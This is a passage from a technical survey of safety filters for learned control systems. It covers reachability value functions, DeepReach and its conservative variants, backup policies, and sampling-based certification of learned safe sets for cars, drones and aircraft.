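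Disturbances add another loss, because the real system drifts away from the plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, handle this for linear models with bounded disturbances. A simple feedback controller keeps the real state within a known set Ω of the planned state. The plan then has to satisfy tighter limits:

- every planned state must stay inside the permitted region even after adding any error in Ω;
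- every planned action must leave room for the feedback controller's corrections;
- the final planned state must be in the terminal set even after adding any error in Ω.

If the car's position could be off by 2 metres, for instance, the planner would have to treat the wall as 2 metres nearer. That alone removes about 7% of the maximal safe set within 40 metres.

The filter in this paper searches for a valid plan that begins with the nominal controller's action. If it can't find one, it uses the closest action that does begin a valid plan. If there is no valid plan, it continues with the last one it found. The terminal set therefore doesn't have to be invariant, as long as it comes with a controller that prevents failure from every state in it.

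Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated mass on a spring with two state variables. The model's mass, spring and damping parameters were 20% off, and the plans had 20 steps. The nominal controller alone broke a limit within the first few steps. The filter kept the system within its limits and changed the actions only near the edge of the safe set. The safety guarantee is statistical because they estimated Ω from 600 measurements. They put the probability that Ω meets its requirements at 97%.

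### Following a fixed backup policy

Searching for a plan at every step takes time. A filter can instead simulate one fixed backup policy and check whether it brings the system to a known safe set, called the base set, within T seconds. The states that pass this check form a safe set, because a system that follows the backup policy from any of them stays on a path that reaches the base set in time and can then stay there forever.

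The set has its own barrier function, which the filter can compute by simulation:

h(x) = min{ smallest safety margin during the simulated run, margin inside the base set at time T }

Suppose the car's backup policy brakes at only 4 m/s² when the brakes can deliver 5. With a long enough horizon, the set is again v² ≤ 8d, or 89% of the maximal safe set. If the policy doesn't brake at all, the set shrinks to the base set. As long as the simulation is accurate, a bad policy makes the set smaller but never adds a false-safe state. The backup policy is therefore a good place to use a neural network, since nobody has to verify the network itself.

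*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) trains the backup policy by reinforcement learning. A run receives a reward of βᴺ if it reaches the base set in N steps without failing, and zero otherwise. Since β is slightly below 1, the policy learns to reach the base set as quickly as possible, which increases the number of states from which it can do so safely within the horizon. The base set is a small ellipsoid around a resting point or steady motion, verified with a Lyapunov function and a linear controller. The ellipsoid's poor shape matters less here because the learned policy extends the certified set beyond it.

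The filter allows only actions that keep the backup route available. The backup policy's own action always qualifies, so at least one action is always allowed. Yun and colleagues assume known dynamics without disturbances. They check the simulated run only at finitely many moments, so they need a smoothness condition to cover the time in between.

One of their tests used a simulated vehicle with three state variables: position across the lane, speed and heading. With a one-second horizon, the learned policy could return safely to the base set from 33% of a grid of permitted states, compared with 23% for a linear controller. Both percentages are of the whole grid, including states from which no policy could recover.

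To measure how much of the maximal safe set they could recover, the team trained another policy with a three-second horizon and compared its learned set with a Hamilton-Jacobi reachability approximation of the maximal set. The learned set covered 98.18% of the safe grid points in that approximation.

The comparison covered a single speed, 5 m/s, on a grid of 256 positions by 241 headings, so it doesn't show how much of the maximal set the method recovers at other speeds. The team's driving tests used the shorter horizon, so their sets were smaller. A longer horizon adds constraints for the filter to check at each step. Still, the result shows that a set that is safe by construction can come close to the maximal one, at least in one slice of a three-dimensional problem.

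The second test used a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, too many to compute a reference set on a grid. The drone had to follow a vertical loop that rose half a metre above a ceiling it was forbidden to cross. The learned policy recovered from 84% of the sampled starting states relevant to this task, and a hand-designed policy recovered from 60%. Near the ceiling, the figures were 69% and 36%. Without a reference set, nobody knows how many of the remaining states were recoverable.

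Neither version crossed the ceiling in 10,000 test runs, but the larger set let the drone follow the loop more closely. Its typical position error was 0.59 metres with the learned backup policy and 1.34 metres with the hand-designed one. A filter based on a standard barrier formula also kept the drone safe, but with an error of 3.71 metres. That formula let the filter adjust only the thrust, although the drone could also have avoided the ceiling by rotating.

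When the team switched off the filter after training, the drone crossed the ceiling in every run. The nominal controller had learned to rely on the filter, so the filter has to stay on.

### Bounding what is missing

An inner approximation alone, such as the quadrotor's, doesn't show how much of the maximal safe set it leaves out. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) bounds the missing share by also proving that some states are unsafe. It divides the permitted states into boxes that are certified safe, certified outside the maximal safe set, or undetermined.

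To find the certified safe boxes, the algorithm starts with all permitted states, then splits and removes boxes much as Strong and colleagues' algorithm does with its cells, but it uses bounds from the model instead of sampled data and chooses the actions itself. It keeps a box if a single action sends the whole box back into the remaining set.

The algorithm only has to test finitely many actions, even though there are infinitely many to choose from. For each box, it calculates upper and lower bounds on the next state that are linear in the action. As the action changes, the test result can change only when one of these bounds crosses the side of a box. These crossings divide the possible actions into finitely many regions, and testing one action from each region is enough.

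A second algorithm builds up the outside region, which starts empty. It adds a box if every action either takes the system out of the permitted states or sends it into the outside region. No state in such a box can be safe. All the safe states must therefore lie in the certified or undetermined boxes, which gives

recovery ≥ certified volume / (certified volume + undetermined volume)

When the smallest boxes in the doubling system are 20/256, or about 0.08, wide, the certified set runs from −0.94 to 0.94, and everything beyond ±1.09 is certified to be outside the maximal safe set. An engineer who didn't know the true boundary could conclude that the certified set covers at least 86% of the maximal safe set. It actually covers 94%, and smaller boxes would narrow the gap.

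Ye and colleagues tested the method on two systems, a car keeping to its lane and an object steering through a turbulent flow. Each system had two state variables and a neural network as all or part of its model. The undetermined region shrank as the boxes got smaller, but the paper shows this only in pictures and doesn't report the region's size.

Computing the certified set with 1,024 divisions per axis took less than four seconds for the car and 80 seconds for the turbulent flow. With 4,096 divisions per axis, the computation for the turbulent flow took 34 minutes. Splitting only the boxes that need it reduces the computation, but the number of boxes along the boundary still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

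The certificates apply to the neural network, not to the vehicle it models. In the lane-keeping test, the network's mean squared error on new samples was about 0.0000005, but a proof about the vehicle would need a bound on the largest error anywhere in the permitted region.

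## Training a neural network to err on the safe side

A neural network can represent the value function of a system that is too large for a grid or for polynomial certificates, such as a quadrotor with thirteen state variables. Standard training treats errors in both directions alike, so the learned set can include unsafe states as easily as it leaves out safe ones. Two methods from November 2026 change the training so that most remaining errors are on the cautious side.

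### DeepReach and its two-sided loss

*DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) trained a network to satisfy the value function's equation at random states, which requires neither a grid nor labels. The network takes a state x and a time horizon τ, in seconds, and returns the value V(x, τ). When τ = 0, V equals the present margin ℓ(x).

Let r be the fastest rate at which any action can make V rise as the state moves and the remaining time runs down. If there is a disturbance, r assumes the worst one. The true value function satisfies

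min{ ℓ − V, r } = 0

This means that V never exceeds the present margin, some action can always keep V from falling, and at least one of the two terms is zero at every state. For a subsolution, both terms only need to be nonnegative.

DeepReach's loss is the average absolute value of the left-hand side. For the car driving at a wall, consider the cautious function d − v²/8 and the dangerous function d − v²/12, with a horizon long enough for the car to stop. At 20 m/s under full braking, the cautious function rises at 5 metres per second and the dangerous one falls at 3.3, so the cautious function has the higher loss.

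Since r depends on the slopes of V, Bansal and Tomlin built the network from sine functions, which represent slopes well. Training starts at τ = 0, where the answer is known, and gradually extends to longer times. In *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes*, Singh, Feng and Bansal (2024) later set V = ℓ + τN, where N is the network's raw output, so that V equals the known answer ℓ at τ = 0. The comparisons below use this version of DeepReach.

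The first test was Air3D, a standard problem in which one aircraft tries to avoid another that is trying to hit it. Its three state variables describe the aircraft's relative position and heading. After 16 hours of training, the network misclassified 0.43% of the volume, counting both kinds of error. A problem with three aircraft and nine state variables took only 20 hours, and the network found unsafe states that analyzing the aircraft in pairs had missed. Bansal and Tomlin acknowledged that prediction errors would make it hard to guarantee safety.

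### Solutions that are too high

Even a loss of zero would not ensure that the network has found the true value function. Suppose a boat drifts towards a long, straight quay at 1 m/s, and its engine can only push it sideways, at up to 1 m/s. Let y be its distance from the quay and x its sideways distance from some mark painted on the quay. Moving sideways doesn't help, so the true value is y − τ. Now consider

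F = max{ y − τ, y − |x| }

This function equals y when τ = 0 and never exceeds y. Where |x| is greater than τ, y and τ both fall by 1 each second, so F stays constant. Where |x| is smaller than τ, the boat can steer towards the mark so that y and |x| both fall by 1 each second, and F again stays constant. The equation fails only on the line x = 0, where the boat can't get closer to the mark and F falls with y. Random samples almost never land on that line.

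F is computed as if the mark were a berth where the boat could stop drifting. With 10 seconds left, a boat 5 metres from the quay and 3 metres to the side of the mark has F = 2 and so counts as safe, but it will hit the quay in 5 seconds.

Jang and Xiao prove in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* that, when there is no disturbance, a function lies on or above the true value if it has bounded slopes, equals ℓ at τ = 0 and satisfies the equation almost everywhere. Any error in such a function is therefore an overestimate, which is the dangerous direction.

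Their proof uses the general theory of such equations, but the idea is simple. Wherever a solution W is below the present margin, r is zero, so no action can make W rise. Follow any sequence of actions until W equals the margin, which happens at the latest when time runs out. W has not risen on the way, so it started at least as high as the margin at that moment, and therefore at least as high as the worst margin on the path. Since this is true for every sequence of actions, it is true for the best one, and W is at least V. (A path that runs along a kink, like the line x = 0, needs extra care, but paths just beside it give the same result.)

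### Why trained networks err in both directions

Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) found in *ConDR* that DeepReach's value was at or below the true one at 66% of states in Air3D and at 47% in Air6D, the same game described with six variables. If the effect described above were the only one, DeepReach would nearly always overestimate safety.

Both games have an adversary, so the proposition doesn't apply to them. Jimenez, Tejerina-Pérez and colleagues (2026), in *Low Residuals, Wrong Value*, explain how the direction of the error depends on who controls the system. They studied a pursuer who is slightly faster than the evader, on a surface that wraps around at its edges. The value is the time until capture. In relative coordinates, the evader's speed cancels only part of the pursuer's, which leaves the equation of a single player who wants the value to be low, so any false solution is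 too low. These solutions correspond to giving the pursuer extra places to catch the evader, just as F gives the boat an extra berth. When neither player dominates in this way, the error has no fixed sign.

Jimenez and colleagues showed in experiments that networks do find false solutions. One common design, which receives the position as sines and cosines, did so in all 30 runs. Its loss was small, but the median share of states with a value within 5% of the truth was 44% in one dimension and 16% in four. A design that also received the distance between the players found the true solution in all 30 runs.

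A smooth network rounds off a sharp kink over a narrow band in which the equation fails. The share of random samples that land in the band is proportional to its width, so training can reduce the loss by narrowing the band while the values on both sides stay wrong. *Viscosity-Informed Generative Actor-Critic for High-Dimensional Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) also warns that a small average error does not rule out violations of this kind.

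Trained networks also make ordinary approximation errors, which the proposition doesn't cover because it assumes the equation holds almost everywhere. If r is slightly negative over a whole region, V can be too high there, and if r is slightly positive where it should be zero, V can be too low. Jang and Xiao report that DeepReach erred on both sides of the boundary for a car with no disturbance. The proposition therefore doesn't predict the errors of a typical trained network, but it shows that reducing the average loss further may not remove the dangerous ones.

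### ConDR

Before ConDR, researchers tried to correct DeepReach with simulated examples. In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) tried many random control sequences from each state and used the best margin they found as a label. The last phase of their training gives extra weight to false-safe errors, according to *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026). *MADR* (2025) extends their method to adversarial disturbances. Both methods still use DeepReach's two-sided loss for the equation itself.

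ConDR, short for Conservative DeepReach, changes that loss so that the network learns a subsolution. It first caps the output:

V = ℓ − τ × softplus(N)

Softplus is a function that is always positive, so V can't exceed the present margin, whatever the network's weights are. The other condition, r ≥ 0, depends on the slopes of V and has to be learned. Training aims for r ≥ ε, where ε is a small positive number, so that errors smaller than ε still leave r nonnegative. The loss has three terms:

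- max(0, ε − r), with weight 1, penalises any shortfall of r below ε.
- min{ |r − ε|, ℓ − V }, with weight 1.2, is zero only if r equals ε or V equals the present margin.
- max(0, r − ε), with weight 0.15, mildly penalises any excess of r above ε.

Without the second and third terms, the network could satisfy the first by classifying every state as unsafe. Together, the terms penalize errors in both directions, but unequally. Where V is well below ℓ, a small shortfall adds 2.2 per unit to the loss and an excess adds 1.35.

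Givens and colleagues prove that the margin ε costs little if the network reaches its target exactly. Let V_ε be the exact solution when r − ε replaces r in the equation. Then

V − ετ ≤ V_ε ≤ V

The upper bound holds because V_ε is a subsolution. The lower bound follows from the function V − ετ. As the remaining time runs down, ετ shrinks by ε per second, so this function can rise ε per second faster than V. It therefore satisfies both inequalities of the shifted equation, and V_ε is the largest function that does. In Air3D, ε was 0.02 and the horizon was one second, so the exact solution would lose at most 0.02 of margin, compared with a collision radius of 0.25.

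The margin also protects against errors in the modelled dynamics. If r is at least ε under the modelled dynamics, and the true dynamics change r by no more than ε, V is still a subsolution for the real system. Givens and colleagues tested this by making the pursuer faster and the evader slower than in the filter's model. Collision rates stayed roughly level until the relative change in speed reached about ε, then rose.

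### Tests against DeepReach and MADR

For Air3D and Air6D, a grid solution provides the true safe set. Givens and colleagues started the aircraft in states known to be safe and let it fly straight until the learned value reached zero. The filter then took over. One adversary always turned towards the aircraft, and a stronger one took its actions from a trained DeepReach model.

| | DeepReach | MADR | ConDR |
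|---|---|---|---|
| **Air3D** | | | |
| Unsafe states called safe | 0.22% | 2.66% | 0.09% |
| Safe states called unsafe | 0.59% | 0.21% | 0.71% |
| Collisions, simple pursuer | 4.6% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Collisions, learned pursuer | 4.0% | 17.2% | 0.4% |
| **Air6D** | | | |
| Unsafe states called safe | 1.23% | 1.96% | 0.06% |
| Safe states called unsafe | 0.32% | 0.40% | 0.65% |
| Collisions, simple pursuer | 3.4% | 4.8% | 2.1% |
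| Collisions, learned pursuer | 9.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |

Without a filter, the simple pursuer hit the aircraft in 17.8% of runs in Air3D. ConDR's filter prevented all of these collisions and intervened about as often as DeepReach's, on 5.5% of steps compared with 5.4%. Four of ConDR's five training runs in Air3D produced no false-safe states. The learned value was at or below the true one at 96% of states in Air3D and 99% in Air6D.

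The improvement in Air6D is much smaller, even though ConDR made fewer false-safe errors there than in Air3D. Since the aircraft started in safe states and the learned set included very few unsafe ones, the collisions more likely happened because the filter chose the wrong turns when it took over.

A cautious offset could also reduce false-safe errors, so Givens and colleagues adjusted every method's threshold to give the same false-safe rate and compared the sizes of the predicted unsafe regions. They allowed 1% of unsafe states to be classified as safe. In Air3D, the predicted unsafe region then covered 8.82% of the state space for ConDR and 9.00% for DeepReach, compared with a true figure of 8.63%. In Air6D, the two methods were nearly equal, at 7.63% and 7.60%.

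This comparison favours ConDR less than the paper's abstract suggests, and it required loosening ConDR's set, which normally has far fewer false-safe states. A test of the filters in Air3D gives stronger evidence for ConDR. DeepReach and MADR could also avoid every collision if their thresholds were raised to at least 0.03, but they then intervened 60% to 80% more often than ConDR did at its normal threshold.

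The two larger systems have no true safe set to compare with, so some starting states may have been unsafe. For three cooperating vehicles with nine state variables, the collision rate fell from 12.6% with DeepReach to 4.2% with ConDR. For a quadrotor with thirteen state variables, it fell from 8.1% to 5.2%. The quadrotor collided in 8.5% of runs without a filter, so DeepReach's filter had barely helped.

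### The network that called every state unsafe

Givens and colleagues also removed parts of ConDR to see what each contributed. Adding only the output cap to DeepReach cut collisions in Air3D from 4.6% to 1.9%. The cap was essential, since a version with all three loss terms and the margin but no cap had a collision rate of 9.0%.

Another version kept the cap and the penalty for shortfalls but dropped the other two terms and the margin. It classified every state as unsafe, so it had no false-safe states, but its aircraft still collided in 34.8% of runs, about twice the rate with no filter.

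The car shows how this can happen. For speeds up to 30 m/s, the function d − 30τ satisfies both conditions for a subsolution. It never exceeds d, and it never decreases as time passes, because d falls by at most 30 metres per second while 30τ falls by exactly 30. With a long enough horizon, the function is negative at every distance that matters, so the filter is always in control. But the filter chooses the action that makes the function rise fastest, and this function doesn't depend on speed, so the filter has no basis for choosing braking over accelerating.

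In Air3D, turning doesn't immediately change the distance between the aircraft, so a value function equal to this distance minus a large multiple of τ gives no reason to turn left rather than right. The turns then depend on accidental slopes in the network's output, and the aircraft would often have been safer flying straight.

A filter needs both a set without false-safe states and a value function whose slopes point away from danger. The terms that stop ConDR from being too cautious therefore help prevent collisions as well as recover safe states.

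### Maximising the claimed set

Jang and Xiao prevent excessive caution more directly. They train the network to make its value W as high as possible, with a penalty wherever r falls below 0.02. They prove that, without disturbances, the true value is the least upper bound of all subsolutions at every safe state. Raising W under this penalty is therefore meant to bring it toward the true value from below.

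The network has four outputs, each capped like ConDR's, and W is the largest of them. The maximum of two subsolutions is also a subsolution, because the controller can follow whichever one is higher. The union of two safe sets is safe for much the same reason. An average of two subsolutions may not be a subsolution, because their best actions can conflict.

The one-sided penalty does not rule out false solutions by itself. The boat's function F satisfies r ≥ 0 everywhere except at x = 0, so random samples would miss the problem under this penalty too. But Jang and Xiao also show that if W is too high by b, the shortfalls of r along the path chosen by W's policy must add up to at least b. In the boat example, F is 2 when the true value is −5. The policy steers to the mark in three seconds without any shortfall, and then F falls by 1 metre per second for the remaining seven seconds. These shortfalls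 add up to the error of 7 metres, and a search for the worst violations could find them.

Such a search has to cover every arrangement of obstacles the robot might meet. Jang and Xiao make this manageable by cutting off the margin at 0.2 units, which leaves the safe set unchanged. Their simulated car travels at most 0.6 units within the one-second horizon, so obstacles more than 0.8 units away can't affect the value. The network receives at most six obstacles, all within a slightly larger window. If the window contains more, the method merges pairs into larger disks that cover both.

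Periodically during training, the search draws 4,096 random windows, adjusts them to make the violations worse and saves the 64 worst for further training. On two million new windows, r was negative in 0.08% with the search, 0.22% without it, and 0.16% when the same amount of extra computation went to random samples instead.

### Recovery on the Dubins car and the quadrotor

The main test used a Dubins car, which moves at constant speed and can only steer. Jang and Xiao retrained five other learned methods that take the obstacles as input. PCR+ExactBC is a version of DeepReach that receives the obstacles' positions and sizes. HJRNO and certFNO map a picture of the obstacles to a whole value function, and OCR and ORN-CBF work from what the robot observes. A sixth method combined precomputed single-obstacle sets. The table shows recovery in four of the nine settings with at most six obstacles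 per window, and each method's highest collision rate in any of the nine.

| Method | One disk | Four disks | Dead ends | Large scene | Highest collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORN-CBF | 100% | 99.6% | 99.3% | 98.8% | 2.7% |
| OCR | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 1.1% |
| HJRNO | 99.8% | 98.7% | 99.1% | 99.5% | 14.6% |
| Combined single-obstacle sets | 99.7% | 98.9% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 1.1% |
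| PCR+ExactBC | 99.8% | 97.0% | 95.4% | 94.4% | 0.6% |
| certFNO | 90.4% | 71.7% | 72.8% | 59.3% | 1.2% |
| Jang and Xiao | 99.7% | 98.5% | 96.7% | 98.0% | 0% |

Only Jang and Xiao's method had no collisions and no false-safe states beyond the error of the reference grid. Some other methods had higher recovery, but they also classified unsafe states as safe. The comparison isn't entirely even, since several methods needed workarounds to handle the larger scenes, and three of them trained for less than half as long as Jang and Xiao's.

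A separate experiment isolates the effect of the loss. The same network trained only on the two-sided loss missed 0.69% of the safe set, but it included some unsafe states and collided in 0.14% of runs. The one-sided version missed 0.89%, about 0.2 percentage points more, but it included no unsafe states and had no collisions.

Jang and Xiao also trained a separate DeepReach model for each of eight scenes. After 48 minutes of training per scene, none of the models had false-safe states beyond the grid's error, but the car still collided in up to 0.7% of runs. They attribute the collisions to the optimistic bias in their proposition. Inaccurate steering near the boundary is at least as plausible a cause, because even the grid solution's policy collided in up to 0.2% of runs.

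Recovery falls when obstacles are crowded together. With eight disks, it was 86%, because merging them increased the area they covered from 10.5% of the scene to 17.3%. The merging itself is safe, but it can produce disks larger than any in training. In one scene with 40 disks, the network classified some unsafe states as safe, all of them in windows with these larger disks.

The effect was stronger for a quadrotor with ten state variables flying among spheres. The method recovered 99.5% of a reference safe set when the spheres were sparse, but only 79% when they were dense. In the dense scenes, 59% of windows contained merged spheres outside the training range. PCR+ExactBC still recovered 99% there but collided in 0.60% of runs, compared with 0.16% for Jang and Xiao's method.

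### From exact solutions to trained networks

ConDR's bound of ετ applies to the exact solution of the shifted equation, which the trained network only approximates. The network violated a subsolution condition at 1% to 3% of 200,000 random samples from each system, compared with 25% to 52% for DeepReach and MADR. If the largest violation anywhere were δ, V could exceed the true value by at most δτ, but no finite sample can establish that maximum. A conformal bound, which is a statistical limit estimated from samples, can cover most states but not all. Jang and Xiao use their theorem as a training target and do not claim that the network satisfies it.

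The convergence theorem for DeepReach leaves a similar gap. Hofgard (2024) proves in *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that the network approaches the true value function if its largest error in the equation shrinks to zero and the true function is smooth. But DeepReach minimises the average error rather than the largest, and many value functions have kinks where two escape routes are equally good. Hofgard found that, after a network had trained for 16 hours, five more minutes of training on the largest sampled error reduced its maximum error.

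A low rate of violations among random samples can also be misleading if the learned policy takes the system to the states where the violations occur. The boat's policy steers towards the mark from both sides, so a boat that starts anywhere within reach ends up on the one line where the equation fails.

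## Testing a learned set and shrinking it

Cautious training makes false-safe states rarer, but it puts no limit on how many remain. An engineer can get such a limit after training by simulating the system from many states in the learned set. If some runs fail, the engineer shrinks the set and tests it again. This works with any training method, because the tests need only the network's outputs.

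### Raising the threshold

The simplest way to shrink the set is to accept only states with a learned value above some threshold δ. In *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, Lin and Bansal (2022) define the required δ as the highest learned value of any state from which the learned policy fails. The learned policy always makes the learned value rise as fast as possible.

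The shifted set then contains no unsafe states. Every policy, including the learned one, fails from any unsafe state, so the learned value there is at most δ. If the learned policy is the filter's only backup, the shift also removes any safe state from which that policy fails.

For the car with overestimated brakes, the learned value is d − v²/12. Its policy is full braking, because lowering the speed raises the value. Among states within 40 metres of the wall from which the car cannot stop in time, the highest learned value is just under 6.7 metres, which occurs 40 metres from the wall at a speed slightly above 20 m/s. With δ set to 6.7 metres, a driver approaching at 20 m/s triggers the filter 40 metres from the wall, and the car stops in time.

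However, the same shift applies everywhere. At 10 metres from the wall, the car could safely travel at 10 m/s, but the shifted set allows only 6.3 m/s. The shifted set covers 83% of the maximal safe set, less than the 89% covered by the rule v² ≤ 8d.

The shifted set isn't invariant either, because the learned value still falls during full braking. So the filter must leave the backup policy in control until the learned value is above δ again. If the car stops within 6.7 metres of the wall, the learned value never gets back above δ.

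Finding the exact δ would mean searching every state for the worst failure. Engineers sample states instead.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose the engineer has fixed a threshold and wants to show that at most a share ε of the set is unsafe. If the true share were larger, a random state would pass its test with probability below 1 − ε, and N independent states would all pass with probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ. The engineer picks N so that this is no more than some small number β:

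N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

With ε = 1% and β = 0.1%, N is 688. If 688 independently sampled states all pass, the engineer can claim with 99.9% confidence that at most 1% of the set is unsafe. Lowering that limit to 0.01% at the same confidence takes about 69,000 samples.

The confidence describes how reliably the test rejects sets that are more than 1% unsafe, of which at most one in a thousand would pass. Raising the confidence takes relatively few extra samples, since lowering β from 0.1% to 10⁻¹⁶ requires only 5.3 times as many. Lowering the violation rate ε takes many more, because the number of samples N grows in proportion to 1/ε.

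The number of state variables doesn't appear in the formula, so the same 688 samples are enough for two state variables or forty. The test estimates only a single number, the unsafe share, whereas learning a boundary requires locating it everywhere, which takes exponentially many samples.

The samples have to be new, though. If a run fails and the engineer raises the threshold just enough to exclude its starting state, the remaining samples all pass by construction, so they are no longer an independent test of the smaller set.

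### Searching for the threshold

Lin and Bansal therefore draw a new batch each time they raise the threshold:

1. Start with a threshold so low that it admits every state.
2. Sample N states at random from those above the threshold.
3. Simulate the learned policy from each one.
4. If any run fails, raise the threshold to the highest learned value among the failures and return to step 2.
5. If no run fails, stop.

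This is an example of scenario optimisation, which replaces infinitely many constraints with a random sample of them. Here, each constraint requires δ to be at least the learned value of one failing state.

Lin and Bansal set ε to 0.1% and β to 10⁻¹⁶. Their formula gave 75,683 simulations per round, about twice as many as the bound above requires. Each round gives a bad set another chance to pass, so strictly one should multiply β by the number of rounds. The search usually took three or four rounds, so this correction makes no practical difference when β is this small.

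They first tested the method on a simulated Dubins car that had to avoid an obstacle with a radius of 0.25 metres. They deliberately stopped training a DeepReach network after 8,000 steps instead of 100,000. The search returned a δ of 0.37 metres, more than the obstacle's radius. Most of the network's errors were in one range of headings, but the shift removed states from the safe set at every heading. The team then trained a second network to predict the outcomes, sorted the states into ten groups by its predictions and found a separate δ for each group. This enlarged the safe set by 35%.

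With a fully trained network, δ was −0.0016. The network had been slightly too cautious, so the test enlarged its set.

The shift removed 26% of the learned set for a system with nine state variables, in which three cars avoid each other. Five of a million new samples from the remaining set failed.

### Allowing some failures

A single failure at a high learned value can force the threshold up and remove much of the set. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, let the engineer keep a set in which k of the N sampled states failed, in return for a weaker claim. The violation rate is at most ε, with confidence 1 − β, if

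Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true failure rate is ε. With k = 0 it reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ. To show with 99.9% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%, the engineer needs 688 samples with no failures, about 920 with one failure, or about 2,400 with ten.

For the three cars, the largest set without a sampled failure filled 56% of the state space, with a guarantee that 99.999% of it was safe. Lowering the guarantee to 99.974% allowed a set that filled 81%. This increased the volume by 45% and the permitted violation rate 26-fold.

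Lin and Bansal derived the same formula from conformal prediction, a statistical method based on ranking. Suppose 100 states are drawn independently and each gets a score for how close its run came to failure. Each state is equally likely to have the worst score, so the last one has a 1% chance of being the worst. This suggests that after 99 successful tests, the next state has about a 99% chance of passing.

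That figure is an average over all the batches of 99 the engineer might have drawn, and a lucky batch can make a set look safer than it is. To be 99.9% confident about the set tested, the engineer can claim only that at least 93% of it is safe. Conformal prediction gives a probability distribution for the safe share, and using the lower end of that distribution leads to the same calculation as above.

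The paper also retrains the network on the simulated outcomes, giving underestimates a thousandth of the weight of overestimates. With a 99.99% guarantee, this increased the three-car set only from 78% to 80% of the state space. It helped much more on a simulated rocket that had to land without entering forbidden zones. No threshold met the target before retraining, but afterwards the set filled 19% of the state space. One-sided training such as ConDR's can also reduce the shift needed, because it lowers the learned values beforehand.

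### When no threshold works

Feng and colleagues used the conformal test to compare DeepReach with their own networks, which they trained with simulated examples. The table gives the share of the state space left in the set after the shift, with at most 0.1% of the set unsafe and β at 10⁻¹⁶.

| System | State variables | DeepReach | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone between floor and ceiling | 2, plus a thrust setting | 0% | 24.6% |
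| Race car on a track | 7 | 0% | 76.1% |
| Quadrotor near a pillar | 13 | 71.3% | 93.7% |

The drone problem is simple enough to solve on a grid, which showed that the true safe set fills 26.2% of the space. The shifted set therefore recovers about 94% of the true set. On a test problem with 40 state variables and a known solution, the method recovered 97% of the true set and DeepReach recovered 38%.

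The new network for the race car needed a shift of only 0.12. DeepReach's network had learned little more than the present distance to the edge of the track, and no shift could rescue it. The car driving at a wall shows why. If the learned value were just d, a car at 40 metres and 25 m/s would have a value of 40, so the threshold would have to exclude everything within 40 metres, including parked cars. Raising a threshold works only if the network ranks most safe states above the unsafe ones. (A representation too coarse to tell safe states from unsafe ones also forces refusals that no threshold can avoid.)

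### What the tests guarantee

The tests bound how often a particular policy fails when started from states drawn in a particular way. This is much weaker than showing that the learned set lies inside the maximal safe set.

A low rate adds up over many uses. If each of 10,000 independent starts has a 0.01% chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one is unsafe is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A thousand robots that each start ten times a day would reach 10,000 starts in one day.

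The controller may also visit the unsafe states far more often than random sampling does. The test estimates the unsafe share of the set's volume, but the filter takes over at the set's edge, which has no volume. Suppose an unsafe strip along the edge makes up 0.1% of the learned set for the car. The set has an even chance of passing the test with 688 samples, but a driver who leaves the braking to the filter enters the strip every time.

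Test results also depend on the policy used. *Reachability Barrier Networks* tested one learned set for three cars in two ways. When the learned policy drove throughout, no run that started in the set ended in a collision. When the cars pursued their goals and a filter adjusted their actions, 0.8% to 2.2% of all runs started in the set and ended in a collision, depending on how quickly the filter let the safety value fall. The paper then used three million simulations of the learned policy to choose a shift. After the shift, neither test had any such collisions, but in 7% to 16% of the filtered runs the cars started outside the shifted set and stayed safe.

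The simulations also have to match reality. If the simulated brakes are stronger than the real ones, more samples only increase confidence in the wrong answer. A run against one disturbance also doesn't show what a worse one would do. Lin and Bansal left worst-case disturbances to future work.

### Testing whole runs

Engineers can deal with part of this problem by testing the complete system in the situations where they plan to use it. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) did this in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* for a simulated car overtaking on a two-way road, a system with ten state variables. They trained five value functions that differed only in their random starting weights. For each one, they measured at 10,000 states how far the learned value exceeded the value its backup policy achieved, and chose a shift large enough to cover 94%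 of these overestimates.

The shifts ranged from 0.87 to 2.37, on a scale where a car in the middle of an empty road has a margin of 10. The nominal controller alone failed in 46% of runs. With the filters, the failure rate ranged from 2% for the smallest shift to 22% for the largest.

A large shift is partly a sign of a poor network, so this comparison doesn't prove that shifting is harmful. But raising the shift for a given network didn't steadily reduce failures. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that switching early puts the backup policy in states that were rare in its training, where it may act unpredictably. They also note that 50 runs per setting is a small sample.

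Changing the threshold changes which states the system visits, so the measurements used to choose it may no longer apply. In the second stage, the team fixes the filter, draws new starting states from the intended conditions and counts how many complete runs fail. They then use the binomial formula to bound the failure rate per run for this combination of filter and controller. If either changes, the engineer has to repeat the test.

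The best single filter failed once in 50 runs. By the formula, its failure rate is at most 17% with 99.9% confidence, so showing a much lower rate with the same confidence would take many more runs.

### Bounding the error everywhere

A proof that covers every state avoids the dependence on sampling. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, prove a limit on the error of a learned value function. Suppose the network is within ε₁ of the correct value when no time remains, and its error in the value function's equation is below ε₂ at every state and time. Then, with τ seconds remaining,

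|learned value − true value| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂τ

Every state with a learned value above this limit is safe, and every state with a learned value below minus this limit is unsafe. The network therefore gives both an inner and an outer approximation of the safe set.

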